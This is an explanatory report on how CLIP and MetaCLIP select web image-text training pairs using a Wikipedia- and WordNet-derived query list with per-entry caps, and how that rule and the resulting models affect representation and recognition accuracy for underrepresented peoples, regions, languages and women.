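# Selecting image-text training data by word frequency, and its effect on underrepresented groups

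## What image-text corpora are and how representation in them is measured

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of computer-vision models that OpenAI built in January 2021. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the web, each with accompanying text, and it could sort photographs into categories for which it had no special training. Many later models learn in the same way. Their makers collect far more images with text than they need, then keep only some. To select CLIP's images, OpenAI drew up a list of about 500,000 words, phrases and names, most of them chosen for how often people write them or look them up. It then searched for images whose text contained an item on the list and took at most 20,000 per item. This method can exclude a larger share of the images of some people, places and customs than of others. The measured difference depends on what one counts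 and what one compares the count with.

### Image-text pairs and alt text

An image-text pair is an image from a web page and the text attached to it. The pool is all the pairs a collector gathers before selection, and the corpus is the pairs that remain for training.

The text is usually alt text, which a page's author can attach to an image using the HTML "alt" attribute. W3C, which maintains web standards, describes it in draft guidance as a short description for people who for any reason cannot view the image, and adds that search engines read it too. Collectors of training data are therefore reusing text written for accessibility and search rankings. Conceptual Captions, an early public corpus, started from about 5 billion web pages and ended with 3.3 million pairs, or roughly one pair for every 1,500 pages, according to *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026).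 Other collectors add the text around the image or similar scraps, a practice that the survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) groups under weak metadata.

Much alt text is missing or useless. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility organisation, ran an automated check on the home pages of the million most visited sites and found 58.6 million images, of which 18.5% had no alt text. Of the images with alt text, 13.4% had a word like "image" or "blank", a file name, or a repetition of neighbouring text. WebAIM also found an average of 39.8 accessibility errors on English pages, 84.6 on Russian ones and 86.4 on Korean ones. The totals are only weak evidence that usable alt text is scarcer outside English, because they include every kind of error (faint text is the most common) and popular home pages are not typical of the web. If it is scarcer, some languages and the places where people speak them have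 fewer usable image-text pairs even before anyone applies a selection rule.

### How CLIP learns, and what zero-shot classification is

CLIP consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length, so that one can compare the two. Training goes through the corpus in batches of *N* pairs. Within a batch the model compares every image with every text, which gives *N*² similarity scores, and only *N* of them belong to true pairs. Write $x_i$ for the vector of image *i* and $y_j$ for the vector of text *j*, both scaled to length one, and let $s_{ij}=x_i\cdot y_j/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a learned number that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. Training lowers the loss

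$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The left-hand term is small when the model identifies the right text for image *i* among all the texts in the batch, and the right-hand term is small when it identifies the right image for text *i*. SigLIP, a later Google variant used in several studies of representation, also trains the model to match images with their texts, but it classifies each of the *N*² combinations separately as a match or not.

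The model learns what a stove is from images whose text contains "stove", contrasted with the other texts in the same batch. If a family posts a picture of its clay hearth with the text "our home, 2014", training will associate the image with homes, but nothing in the pair connects it with stoves. If the text were only a file name, the model would learn almost nothing from the image. A group can therefore have many images in a corpus and still gain little from them if the attached text does not name what the images show.

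Zero-shot classification uses the two encoders to label an image without further training. The user writes candidate labels, usually inside a short sentence such as "a photo of a stove", and runs each through the text encoder. The model picks the label whose vector is closest to the image's vector. Because it can only choose from the labels it is given, a different list can change the result for the same image. OpenAI warns of this in its *Model Card* for CLIP and advises users to keep to English, the only language in which it purposefully trained or evaluated the model.

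### What OpenAI disclosed about WebImageText

OpenAI called its corpus WebImageText. Researchers often shorten this to WIT, which is also the name of an unrelated dataset that Google drew from Wikipedia and described in *WIT* (2021). *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) quotes OpenAI's account. OpenAI collected 400 million image-text pairs from "a variety of publicly available sources on the Internet" by searching for pairs whose text included one of 500,000 queries, and it took up to 20,000 pairs per query to roughly balance the results. The account also describes the four parts of the query list. In the model card, OpenAI mentions "crawling a handful of websites" and using existing image collections, including YFCC100M, a large set of Flickr photographs. It used only sites with policies against excessively violent and adult images, and it does not intend to release the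 corpus.

OpenAI also says in the card that the data leans towards the people and societies most connected to the internet, and so towards "more developed nations, and younger, male users". This is the card's only general statement about who is in the data. It is a plausible guess by the people best placed to make one, but OpenAI inferred it from how it gathered the data, and the card gives no counts of countries, ages or genders to support it.

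OpenAI published neither the list nor the size of the pool, and it left two of the frequency thresholds vague. When Xu and colleagues, mostly at Meta, rebuilt the procedure as MetaCLIP, they had to estimate those thresholds and use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, in place of OpenAI's unknown sources. Any counts they made therefore describe MetaCLIP's corpus, and are evidence about WebImageText only to the extent that the two pools are similar.

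Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect WebImageText, its 2021 corpus, but people still use the models trained on it. Hugging Face, a site that distributes models, lists 6.4 million downloads in a single month for one version of CLIP. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers 194 public models and 24 training sets, including OpenAI's 400 million pairs. MetaCLIP follows OpenAI's recipe for building the corpus as closely as the public description allows. At the same corpus size, it reaches 70.8% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, against 68.3% for OpenAI's model of the same type. The makers of LAION and DataComp, the best-known open corpora, used a trained CLIP model to score how well each image matched its text, and kept or dropped pairs based on the score. Xu and colleagues call this a form of distilling WebImageText, and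 it means that whatever CLIP failed to learn from its own corpus can affect what gets into the next one.

### Three meanings of "underrepresented"

Writers on this subject use the word "underrepresented" for three different shortfalls, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A group has a *population shortfall* when its share of the corpus is smaller than its share of the world's people. It has a *selection shortfall* when its share of the corpus is smaller than its share of the pool, which means the selection rule removed its pairs at a higher rate than other people's. It has an *accuracy shortfall* when the trained model recognises its images less accurately than other people's.

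Simple arithmetic links the two shortfalls that concern shares. Let *w* be a group's share of the world's people, *q* its share of the pool and *c* its share of the corpus. Then

$$\frac{c}{w}=\frac{q}{w}\times\frac{c}{q}$$

The factor *q/w* depends on who puts captioned images on the web and which sites the collector visits, while *c/q* depends only on the selection rule. *c/q* equals the group's pass rate (the share of its pairs in the pool that survive selection) divided by the pass rate of the whole pool. No similar formula gives accuracy from *c*.

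A hypothetical example shows how much the three can differ. It has a world of three countries, a pool of 1,000 image-text pairs and a corpus of 200 pairs.

| Country | Share of people | Pairs in pool | Pairs in corpus | Pass rate | Share of corpus | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 20% | 700 | 100 | 14% | 50% | 80% |
| Eastland | 30% | 200 | 60 | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Southland | 50% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 20% | 80% |

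Southland has half the people but only a fifth of the corpus, which is a population shortfall. Even so, the selection rule favoured it more than any other country, and the model handles its images well, perhaps because its household goods look much like Northland's. Northland is the only country with a selection shortfall. Its share falls from 70% of the pool to 50% of the corpus, which a cap on common words might well cause, but its share of the corpus is still far larger than its share of the population. Eastland's share of the corpus matches its share of the population and exceeds its share of the pool, yet the model fails on its images most often, perhaps because Eastlanders caption their pictures with jokes. Which country seems worst affected therefore depends on whether the corpus is compared with the population, the corpus is compared with the pool, or the model's errors are measured.

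OpenAI tested CLIP on FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled for race, gender and age. On the task of telling men from women, CLIP was most accurate for faces labelled Middle Eastern (98.4%) and least accurate for those labelled White (96.5%). The differences are small and the task is easy, but few people would infer from them that White faces were scarce in WebImageText, CLIP's training corpus, so accuracy on this task does not indicate the make-up of the corpus. CLIP's model card also reports significant disparities by race and gender when the candidate labels included crimes and animals, so the results depend heavily on the choice of task.

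Only the accuracy shortfall can be measured directly for WebImageText, because OpenAI released trained models but withheld the corpus. Even with an open corpus, researchers still need a way to tell which group an image-text pair belongs to. A word-based selection rule uses only the text, so a count of the word "Nigeria" would include an advertisement for flights to Nigeria but miss a photo of a wedding in Lagos captioned "our big day".

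A group can appear often in a corpus but mostly in demeaning image-text pairs, so its frequency does not measure how it is depicted. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer et al., 2024) treats a model's ability to interpret images from many cultures and income levels as separate from its tendency to repeat social stereotypes.

### Dollar Street and GeoDE

To measure an accuracy shortfall one needs photographs of comparable things from different places, with reliable labels. Two sets do most of this work.

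Dollar Street began as a project of Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that sent photographers into people's homes. *The Dollar Street Dataset* (Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, 2022) turned the pictures into a machine learning dataset of 38,479 images, showing 289 household items, from toothbrushes to stoves, in 404 homes across 63 countries. Some of the homes had no internet access, so a web crawl could not have supplied these pictures. Each image is labeled with the household's monthly income, from about $27 to $19,671. This figure is consumption per adult, estimated from what the family reported, including home-grown food, and adjusted for local prices.

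The set has 45 images from Canada and 4,704 from India, so accuracy is measured on far fewer images for some countries than for others. Most researchers group the homes by income instead of by country.

Recognition accuracy rises steeply with household income. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues matched 96 of the items to ImageNet categories and tested seven families of older models, none of them CLIP, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's five best guesses. Average accuracy was 18.0% for the poorest quarter of images, then 34.1%, 44.7% and 57.4% for the successively richer quarters. Earlier, *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (De Vries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) had found that commercial image-recognition services were 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate on images from the United States than on those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. The University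 of Michigan's *Biases in large image text AI model favor wealthier Western perspectives* (2023) describes a test of CLIP in which researchers correlated household income with the model's similarity score for each image and its label, instead of marking answers right or wrong. For example, a refrigerator from a wealthier home scored higher than one from a poorer home.

Part of these gaps may come from the labels. Dollar Street tags objects by what the family uses them for, so where people clean their teeth with their fingers, a picture of a hand may be tagged "toothbrush". *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) adds the name of the object shown, which for one "bed" was a straw mat. A model that answers "mat" for that picture is right about the object but is marked wrong, and this probably happens more often with pictures from poor homes. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues found that one model, after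 further training on Dollar Street images, reached about 75% in every income group, so a model can learn to recognize the pictures from poor homes. But the extra training both showed the model new kinds of stove and taught it the tagging convention, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people through the crowd-work company Appen to photograph specified objects for *GeoDE*, at $1.08 an image. They obtained 61,940 images in 40 classes, spread roughly evenly over Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia. "The Americas" means Central and South America, mainly Argentina, Colombia and Mexico, so Europe is the only one of the six regions that represents the rich West. The dataset doesn't include contributors' incomes. Contributors needed a phone that could run Appen's app, so the poorest households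 in Dollar Street would probably not have qualified.

On GeoDE, a mid-sized CLIP model labelled 85.8% of European images and 78.7% of African ones correctly. Accuracy for the other regions, including East Asia at 79.9%, fell between these. The gaps were much larger for some individual objects. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves from the Americas but 67% of those from East Asia. To test whether chance could explain such differences, Ramaswamy and colleagues shuffled the images into six random groups 500 times and measured how much accuracy varied. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in at least one real region fell outside the range that chance would produce 95% of the time. This was still true of 21 objects under a much stricter threshold that allows for testing 40 objects at once.

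The regional differences are real, but they are larger because Ramaswamy and colleagues picked objects that they expected to look different around the world. Some low scores may also have more to do with English than with geography. CLIP got only 37.3% of "dustbins" right overall, and an American would call a dustbin a trash can. Neither GeoDE nor Dollar Street can show how well a model recognises people, because GeoDE's contributors were told to keep people out of the frame and the Dollar Street tests score household objects. To test models on faces, researchers need collections such as FairFace.

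## The query list: which words and names qualify

OpenAI selected image-text pairs for CLIP using a list of 500,000 entries from English Wikipedia and WordNet, a database in which lexicographers at Princeton University grouped English words by meaning. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), who introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, wanted to cover "as broad a set of visual concepts as possible". Two earlier teams that trained on loosely labelled web images had restricted themselves to 1,000 and 18,291 categories. Some people's names are far more likely to qualify for the list than others, although the rules are mechanical and are not based on where people live or what they look like.

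### The four sources and MetaCLIP's reconstruction

OpenAI's published description of the list is a three-sentence footnote. The company started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. It added pairs of adjacent words with high "pointwise mutual information", a measure of how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance. It also added the names of Wikipedia articles above "a certain search volume". Finally, it added all the WordNet synsets (groups of synonyms for one concept, such as "car" and "automobile") that were not yet on the list. OpenAI doesn't state in the footnote how many entries came from each source.

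Xu and colleagues built the list to reach a fixed total. They included all the qualifying words and all the synsets, set the cut-off for word pairs so that about 100,000 qualified, and filled the remaining places with article titles.

| Source | Entries in MetaCLIP's list | Share of list | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in English Wikipedia | 251,465 | 50.3% | 100 occurrences (from OpenAI) |
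| Word pairs in English Wikipedia | 100,646 | 20.1% | pointwise mutual information of 30 (estimated) |
| Titles of Wikipedia articles | 61,235 | 12.2% | view frequency of 70 (estimated) |
| WordNet synsets | 86,654 | 17.3% | none |

OpenAI's footnote doesn't mention an allowance of 100,000 for word pairs. A smaller allowance would have left more room for Wikipedia titles, and a larger one less, so OpenAI's list may contain many more names of people and places than MetaCLIP's, or many fewer.

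Xu and colleagues couldn't find search volumes for Wikipedia titles, so they used page views from 26 randomly chosen days between April 2018 and September 2022. Page views are only a rough stand-in for searches, because readers often reach an article by clicking a link in another one. The period also extends past January 2021, when OpenAI released CLIP, so MetaCLIP's list can include people who became famous too late to be in OpenAI's.

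### What a floor of 100 occurrences does to rare names

English Wikipedia has a few billion words, so a word needs only a few uses in every hundred million to qualify. Xu and colleagues' examples include "ivailo", a Bulgarian first name, and "vikernes", the surname of a Norwegian musician, which matched 12 and 33 captions respectively in a pool of 1.6 billion pairs. About 114,000 of the 500,000 entries matched no caption. The list therefore includes many words that people rarely or never use in captions, and a name that falls below the threshold must be very rare in Wikipedia, though not necessarily in the world.

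The rule counts how often a surname occurs in English Wikipedia, not how many people have it. In a hypothetical case, a surname that occurs 90 times across forty short articles about different people falls below the minimum count, while one that occurs 150 times in a single long article about one politician qualifies. One well-documented man can therefore be enough to put his surname on the list, while a surname shared by thousands of people in a country with few English biographies may stay off it.

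An ethnonym, the name of a people, qualifies more easily because it recurs in articles about the people's language, region and history. The names most at risk of exclusion are those of small peoples with a few short articles, and of peoples whose name is changing. The North Africans whom English speakers long called Berbers increasingly call themselves Amazigh. Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, still used "Berbers" as its main label for them when Nesterov, Hollink and van Ossenbruggen collected data for *How Contentious Terms About People and Cultures are Used* (2023), and editors later switched it to "Amazigh". Both words are probably common enough to qualify. But when a small people's own name replaces one that outsiders gave it, the old name's occurrences don't count toward the 100 that the new name needs.

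Variant spellings also split a word's count. Suppose an embroidered cloth appears 240 times in Wikipedia under three spellings, used 90, 80 and 70 times. It gets no entry, though 100 mentions under a single spelling would have been enough. If the split were 130, 60 and 50, the most common spelling would qualify, but captions using the other two wouldn't match it. This mostly affects names from languages written in other scripts, such as Arabic, Amharic or Bengali, when writers transliterate them differently. Accents have the same effect, since "Maori" and "Māori" are counted separately unless the accents are removed first.

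### Word pairs and pointwise mutual information

Let $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ be the shares of all words in a text that are *x* and *y*, and let $p(x,y)$ be the share of positions where *x* and *y* appear together. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the natural logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would by chance. If the words are unrelated, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. In a sample of 50 million words from Wikipedia, "puerto" occurs 1,938 times and "rico" 1,311 times. If they were scattered at random, they would occur together about 0.05 times (1,938 × 1,311 / 50,000,000). They actually occur together 1,159 times, roughly 22,800 times as often, which gives a PMI of 10.03. "Of" and "and" both occur more than a million times, but they occur together about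 40 times less often than expected by chance, so their PMI is −3.7.

PMI is higher for pairs of rare words. Suppose that in the same sample two unusual words occur 20 times each, always together, as the first name and surname of a little-known person might. Their PMI is the logarithm of 20 × 50,000,000 / (20 × 20), which is 14.7 and well above Puerto Rico's. Two ordinary words that occur 4,000 and 5,000 times, and also appear together 20 times, have a PMI of only 3.9, even though the two phrases are equally common. Under this measure a foreign-sounding name scores high if Wikipedia contains it at all, and a name made of everyday English words, such as the West African talking drum, scores low, though it could still get on the list as an article title.

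It is uncertain whether MetaCLIP's word pairs have this bias toward rare pairs. Xu and colleagues give their threshold of 30 without a formula, and ordinary PMI cannot reach 30 here. If each word must occur at least *c* times in a text of *N* words, the highest possible score is log(*N*/*c*), for two words that occur *c* times each and never appear apart. With a minimum of 100 occurrences and a base-2 logarithm, a score of 30 would require a text of about 107 billion words, far more than English Wikipedia has. Xu and colleagues must have used a variant, and common variants give extra weight to frequent pairs to correct the bias toward rare ones. OpenAI's footnote contains no formula either, so the rule for word pairs may have helped rare two-word names or worked against them.

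### Whom Wikipedia covers

Wikipedia titles are the source most likely to contain the full names of particular people. Even if all 61,235 of MetaCLIP's titles were people's names, they would cover only about one in thirty of the 1,865,516 biographies on English Wikipedia at the start of 2022. Even if every word pair were also a person's name, coverage would be just under 9%. Most people with a Wikipedia article therefore have no entry for their full name, whatever their gender or country, and those who do are the people English-speaking readers look up.

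Men outnumber women by about four to one among all biographies on English Wikipedia. WikiProject Women in Red, a volunteer group that writes missing articles about women, counted 435,186 women among 2,135,812 biographies on 20 June 2026, or 20.4%. The share was 15.5% in October 2014 and 18.7% in January 2021, when CLIP came out. Koren (2025) reports in *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia* that the ratio is at least as lopsided in nearly every other language edition.

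Sport accounts for much of the gender gap in biographies of younger people. In Andrew Gray's analysis of biographies of living people, published by Women in Red, women are 24.5% of those born in the 1990s but 50.5% once athletes are left out. For people born in the 1940s, leaving out athletes raises the share only from 19.3% to 22.7%.

In at least one profession, women are now more likely than men to have a Wikipedia article. According to WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers* (2026), a census of biology faculty at 146 American research universities found a biography for 9.36% of the 2,104 women and 7.47% of the 3,721 men. The men still have more articles, about 278 to the women's 197, because there are more of them. Bayer and Czarking0 (2026), in *Women in blue?*, a review of the same research, date the reversal to 2022, which is too late to have affected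 OpenAI's list.

These figures describe Wikipedia, and the effect on the query list could be much smaller. Women and men in most countries share surnames, so a surname that qualifies because of a male politician also matches captions about women with that name. "Woman" and "girl" are common enough to pass the floor easily. Regional gaps are probably harder to close, because surnames, place names and names of dishes cluster by region. If Wikipedia's editors write little about a district of Chad, the names of its villages, families and foods may all fall below the floor.

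The list's regional coverage is difficult to sum up in one percentage, since an article can be about a place, a person or a plant. Critics of English Wikipedia say that editors from Europe and North America write most of its articles on African subjects. The list includes most countries. Xu and colleagues checked the 211 country and territory names in a test where a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and found that 190 were entries with at least one matching caption. There is little evidence about smaller places. Spokane, a city of a little over 200,000 people in the state of Washington, has its own entry with 53,000 matches, but nobody appears to have published a count of how many African or Indonesian cities of that size have one. Anyone could make that count without access to the images, because Meta has published its code and the number of matches per entry.

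### WordNet's terms for people

MetaCLIP takes 86,654 entries from WordNet. The version of WordNet that Nesterov and colleagues examined has 117,791 definitions. The difference probably comes from removing duplicates, since separate concepts often share a name, such as "bank" for both the side of a river and a place that holds money.

ImageNet's makers also took their categories from WordNet. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) reviewed all 2,832 categories of person in the full ImageNet collection. Twelve graduate students in their department, from four countries, flagged a category as unsafe if its name was offensive in itself, like a slur, or could offend when applied to a stranger's photograph, like a term for a religion or sexual orientation. They flagged 1,593 categories, or 56%. Yang and colleagues judged that only 158 of the other 1,239 could be identified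 from a picture. A photograph cannot show that someone is a philanthropist, for example.

The 56% overstates the problem for a query list because it includes words that are not slurs, such as the names of religions. Labelling a stranger's photograph with a religion is a bad idea, but including the religion's name in a query list does no harm and helps to keep captions that mention it. Slurs do pose a problem. When ImageNet's makers built it in 2009, they removed every synset whose definition contained "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur", but some slurs still got through. OpenAI's footnote refers to "all" synsets and describes no removal. If OpenAI followed it literally, its list contained both the slurs that ImageNet's makers had caught and the ones they had missed.

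WordNet's own warnings are a poor basis for cleaning up the query list. Nesterov and colleagues searched WordNet for 75 English terms that museum and heritage professionals consider contentious, and used software to discard harmless senses. That left 117 headwords containing such a term, only 11 of which carried any warning. Some of the 117 are probably harmless, since about 28% of the hits in a hand-checked sample from several databases were irrelevant. The warnings are also inconsistent. WordNet defines "coolie" as an ethnic slur, and describes "Negro" as archaic and pejorative in one place but lists it without comment as a synonym of "colored" in another.

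The selection rule treats a slur on the query list like any other entry. If fewer than 20,000 captions contain it, the rule keeps them all, as it does for a rare ethnonym. MetaCLIP counteracts this to some extent by deleting texts with keywords for unsafe content, though Xu and colleagues don't print the keywords. A simple blocklist would be a poor remedy because matching a word cannot separate abuse from self-description. WordNet lists "queer" as a synonym of an offensive term for a gay man, but many people use it proudly of themselves. The word matched about 19,000 captions in MetaCLIP's pool, just under the 20,000 cap, so all of them were eligible to stay.

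WordNet's entries are also poorly suited to matching the names of peoples because they are in lower case. MetaCLIP's matching is case-sensitive, so "berber" wouldn't match the caption "Berber women weaving", and the capitalised word has to qualify through Wikipedia instead. Xu and colleagues noticed that many capitalised words were missing and tried adding WordNet's terms in that form, but dropped the idea when accuracy on ImageNet fell. They suspected that capitalised matches brought in worse writing, or that the test's labels were mostly in lower case. ImageNet is a poor test of how well a list handles the names of peoples, because only three of the 1,000 categories in the standard test are for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

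### Whether a missing name keeps a picture out

Pictures of a people can be in the corpus even if the people's name is not on the list, because a caption needs only one match and most captions contain some ordinary word. The most common entries in MetaCLIP include "of", with 120 million matches, "in", "photo" and "1". Captions with at least one match contain 3.5 entries on average. A picture of a girl from the Hamar, a people of southern Ethiopia, might have the caption "Hamar girl at the market in Turmi", which matches on "girl", "market" and "in" even if neither the people nor the town has an entry. CLIP then trains on the whole caption, and its text encoder breaks unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, so it can learn "Hamar" from a pair that was included because of "market".

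Matching removes about half of the English pairs in MetaCLIP's pool. Xu and colleagues print nine rejected captions, which look more like leftover computer text than unusual English. They include "control_14ct", "product-img" and a hyphenated article title about electric cars. Only one, a street address mostly in capitals, could pass for an ordinary caption. Nine selected examples cannot show who wrote the other rejected captions, but they suggest that formatting matters more than vocabulary.

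The list itself excludes captions that contain no listed word. A portrait captioned only with the sitter's name is at risk if neither the first name nor the surname is listed, and so is a photo of a dish labelled only with a rare spelling of its name. This probably affects people from places that English Wikipedia covers thinly more often, though people with common names such as Maria or David are at little risk almost anywhere.

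When an entry is missing from the list, captions that match other entries lose only their guaranteed place in the corpus. In MetaCLIP, a caption that contains an entry with fewer than 20,000 matches is always kept, whereas a caption that matches only "of" has about one chance in 6,000. The Hamar girl's chance depends on how common "girl" and "market" are, and on whether her caption contains a rarer listed word. Xu and colleagues deleted words such as "of" and "photo" from the list and found almost no difference in their results, because the cap already limits each of them to 20,000 pairs in a corpus of 400 million. For a group whose captions match nothing else, the same deletion would mean complete exclusion, which tests of average accuracy would hardly detect.

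There is some direct evidence that models can learn things whose names are not entries. Xu and colleagues checked the category names of standard recognition tests against their list. Only one of the 200 bird species in one test was an entry with any matching captions, and none of the 196 car models in another was. MetaCLIP's larger model still identified 75.9% of the birds and 84.7% of the cars correctly. Captions that named a species of albatross or a model of Toyota were presumably selected because they contained "albatross" or "Toyota". Having an entry also doesn't guarantee that a model will recognize something. On the test of identifying countries from photographs, 190 of the 211 names were entries, but the same model was right only 30.9% of the time, since a photograph often doesn't show which country it was taken in.

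Xu and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be higher across their tests where more of the category names were entries. Accuracy on birds and cars was higher than this tendency would predict. Birdwatchers and car dealers post huge numbers of precisely captioned pictures, so enough are selected even when each has a low chance. A people with only a few thousand captioned photographs on the whole web could lose most of them from the training data if its name were not an entry, because their selection would not be guaranteed.

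### The list that Xu and colleagues rejected

Xu and colleagues first tried drawing the list from the captions themselves, which avoids dependence on Wikipedia. They counted the terms in the raw captions and kept the 500,000 most common, the rarest of which occurred 130 times. The most frequent terms were much like those on OpenAI's list, but the rare ones were very different, and Xu and colleagues rejected the list for "low-quality spelling/writing". They also trained models on data selected with it and found that the benefit of the cap ran out sooner, because badly written terms filled the rare end of the list. They report no accuracy figures for this experiment and no sample of the rejected terms, so readers cannot tell how many were typing errors or product codes and how many were names or dialect words.

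A caption-derived list would have left out some rare names. With a minimum of 130 captions, it would have dropped four of the five examples that Xu and colleagues print from the least-matched entries: "ivailo", "vikernes", "peria" (50 matches) and "ankoku" (20). Only "Kunta Kinte", the hero of Alex Haley's novel *Roots*, would have stayed, with 201. But a name with 33 captions can lose at most 33 pairs. A caption-derived list would include names that appear in hundreds or thousands of captions but rarely in Wikipedia, such as those of local dishes, garments and festivals, and these names have more to gain.

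Rejecting it is still reasonable. If every common misspelling had an entry, the selection rule would guarantee thousands of badly written captions a place in the training data, and models learn less from those. A compromise would be to keep the Wikipedia and WordNet entries that have matches and replace the 114,000 that have none with frequent terms from captions, perhaps after a person has reviewed them. Xu and colleagues report only a complete replacement of the list.

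Their standard of quality has stayed in use. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which extends the method to other languages, describes the entries as high-quality concepts from text written by human experts, and Yih's (2026) slides on MetaCLIP still present WordNet and Wikipedia as the "quality signal". "Experts" is a fair description of WordNet's lexicographers but fits Wikipedia's writers less well. Wikipedia supplies more than four fifths of the list, and volunteers write it. They are supposed to use formal standard English, and about 10–15% of them are women, by Koren's figure.

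A word from Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish or African American English can qualify as a Wikipedia word only if editors quote or discuss it often enough. Pidgin "wetin", which means "what", has to reach 100 uses in an encyclopedia whose editors would normally write "what". Captions in these varieties share many words with standard English, so most of them can match an entry on the list. They are less likely to have a guaranteed place in the training data, because their distinctive words are the least likely to be entries. A word count cannot distinguish a misspelling from a spelling that follows how people in Lagos or Atlanta speak, but someone who knows the variety could do so by reading the list.

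Xu and colleagues judged their choices mainly by accuracy on ImageNet and 25 other common tests. The categories in these tests have standard English names, so including Nigerian Pidgin names for things in the query list would not have raised a model's scores.

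## Matching captions and capping the pairs per entry

The make-up of the corpus depends on the 500,000 entries used as search terms, how the selector matches captions to them, and how many pairs it takes for each one. OpenAI described the matching and capping in a single sentence, which Xu and colleagues turned into a short program. The match counts below are for MetaCLIP's pool, not WebImageText. That pool came from Common Crawl pages from 2021 to 2023.

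### Matching a caption to entries

The program searches each caption for the exact characters of every entry and records which entries it finds. It ignores the image. An entry apparently has to appear as a separate word, because Xu and colleagues list "johnny_cash_chili_dog (2)" among the rejected captions even though it contains "cash" and "dog". A caption for a Hanukkah party template also failed, probably because hyphens joined its words. So a caption that correctly names a person or a festival can still match nothing if it is a file name or the end of a web address.

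About half of the English pairs are dropped at this step because their captions match no entry on the list. The remaining 1.6 billion pairs have 5.6 billion matches, spread very unevenly across the entries.

| Matches in MetaCLIP's pool | Entries | Share of the list | Share of all matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114,000 | 23% | 0% |
| 1 to 20,000 | about 370,000 | 74% | about 5% |
| More than 20,000 | 16,000 | 3% | about 95% |

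Xu and colleagues give the last share as 94.5%, though the share calculated from their rounded totals is 95.5%. With either figure, the 370,000 entries in the middle row, the tail entries, average only 700 to 800 matches each. The 16,000 entries in the last row are the head entries.

### The chance of keeping a pair

Write $n_e$ for the number of captions in the pool that match entry *e*, and *t* for the cap. The program gives each entry a probability of min(1, *t*/$n_e$). An entry with 40,000 matches and a cap of 20,000 has a probability of one half, and any entry with 20,000 matches or fewer has a probability of 1. The program then goes through the pool one pair at a time. For each entry that the caption matches, it draws a random number between 0 and 1, and it keeps the pair as soon as one draw falls below that entry's probability. If every draw fails, it drops the pair. For a caption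 that matches the set of entries *E*, the chance of selection is

$$P(\text{keep})=1-\prod_{e\in E}\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{n_e}\right)\right)$$

Suppose a caption matches exactly three entries: "Black", "street" and "Tokyo".

| Entry | Matches in the pool | Chance from this entry alone |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 33 million | 0.06% |
| street | 1 million | 2.0% |
| Tokyo | 713,000 | 2.8% |

The chance that all three draws fail is 0.9994 × 0.98 × 0.972, or about 95.2%, so the program keeps the pair with a probability of about 4.8%. If the caption also contained "queer", which has about 19,000 matches, the probability would be 100%. "Black" adds almost nothing to the probability, which usually depends mostly on the rarest entry in the caption.

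Long captions are more likely to be kept than short ones, because they get more draws and are more likely to contain a rare entry. Xu and colleagues list some captions that matched but were not selected in any draw, including "barn wedding", "Whitby castle" and "beach". Those that were kept include a long string of search terms for women's sunglasses that ends in Portuguese. A family's two-word photo caption is therefore less likely to be kept than a shop's list of product features. A headline about why the Kilimanjaro trek should be on the reader's bucket list was also dropped. Matching a tail entry would have guaranteed its selection, so "Kilimanjaro" either is not an entry or has more than 20,000 matches. Place names from outside the rich world are not necessarily rare in English captions.

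The cap limits how many pairs an entry can bring into the corpus, not how many pairs in the corpus contain it. Xu and colleagues write that only 20,000 of the pool's 54 million texts containing "photo" remain, but their own program must keep more, since a caption with "photo" in it can also get in through another word. One caption they list as kept is "photo of antique silver top break revolver". It had about one chance in 2,700 of being kept through "photo" and one in 6,000 through "of", so it almost certainly got in through a rarer word.

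Xu and colleagues draw at random from all the captions that match an entry, but OpenAI doesn't say how it chose 20,000 pairs for a query that had more. If it took the first 20,000 that its search returned, the pairs for common words could have come mostly from the websites it searched first, which would matter for representation. The cap affected only a minority of OpenAI's queries. If no pair had counted towards two queries, 400 million pairs could have filled only 20,000 queries, or 4% of the list. Overlap raises that number, but not enough to bring most of the list up to the cap.

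### What the cap does for rare entries

Selection keeps all of a tail entry's pairs but only one in four matched pairs overall, so the entry's share rises fourfold. For example, an entry with 12,000 matches makes up 0.00075% of the 1.6 billion matched pairs and 0.003% of the 400 million selected ones. In the formula that compares a group's share of the corpus with its share of the pool, *c/q* is 4, because the entry's pass rate is 100% and the average is 25%. The rise is about eightfold if the pool includes all the English pairs, half of which matched nothing.

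An entry with 12 matches still has 12 images after capping, and its higher share only means that the model sees them more often. Xu and colleagues trained every model on 12.8 billion pairs, counting repeats, so a model goes through the full matched pool 8 times or the 400 million selected pairs 32 times. With the selected pairs, it sees the same 12 images four times as often, which helps it remember them but gives it no new faces, houses or dishes.

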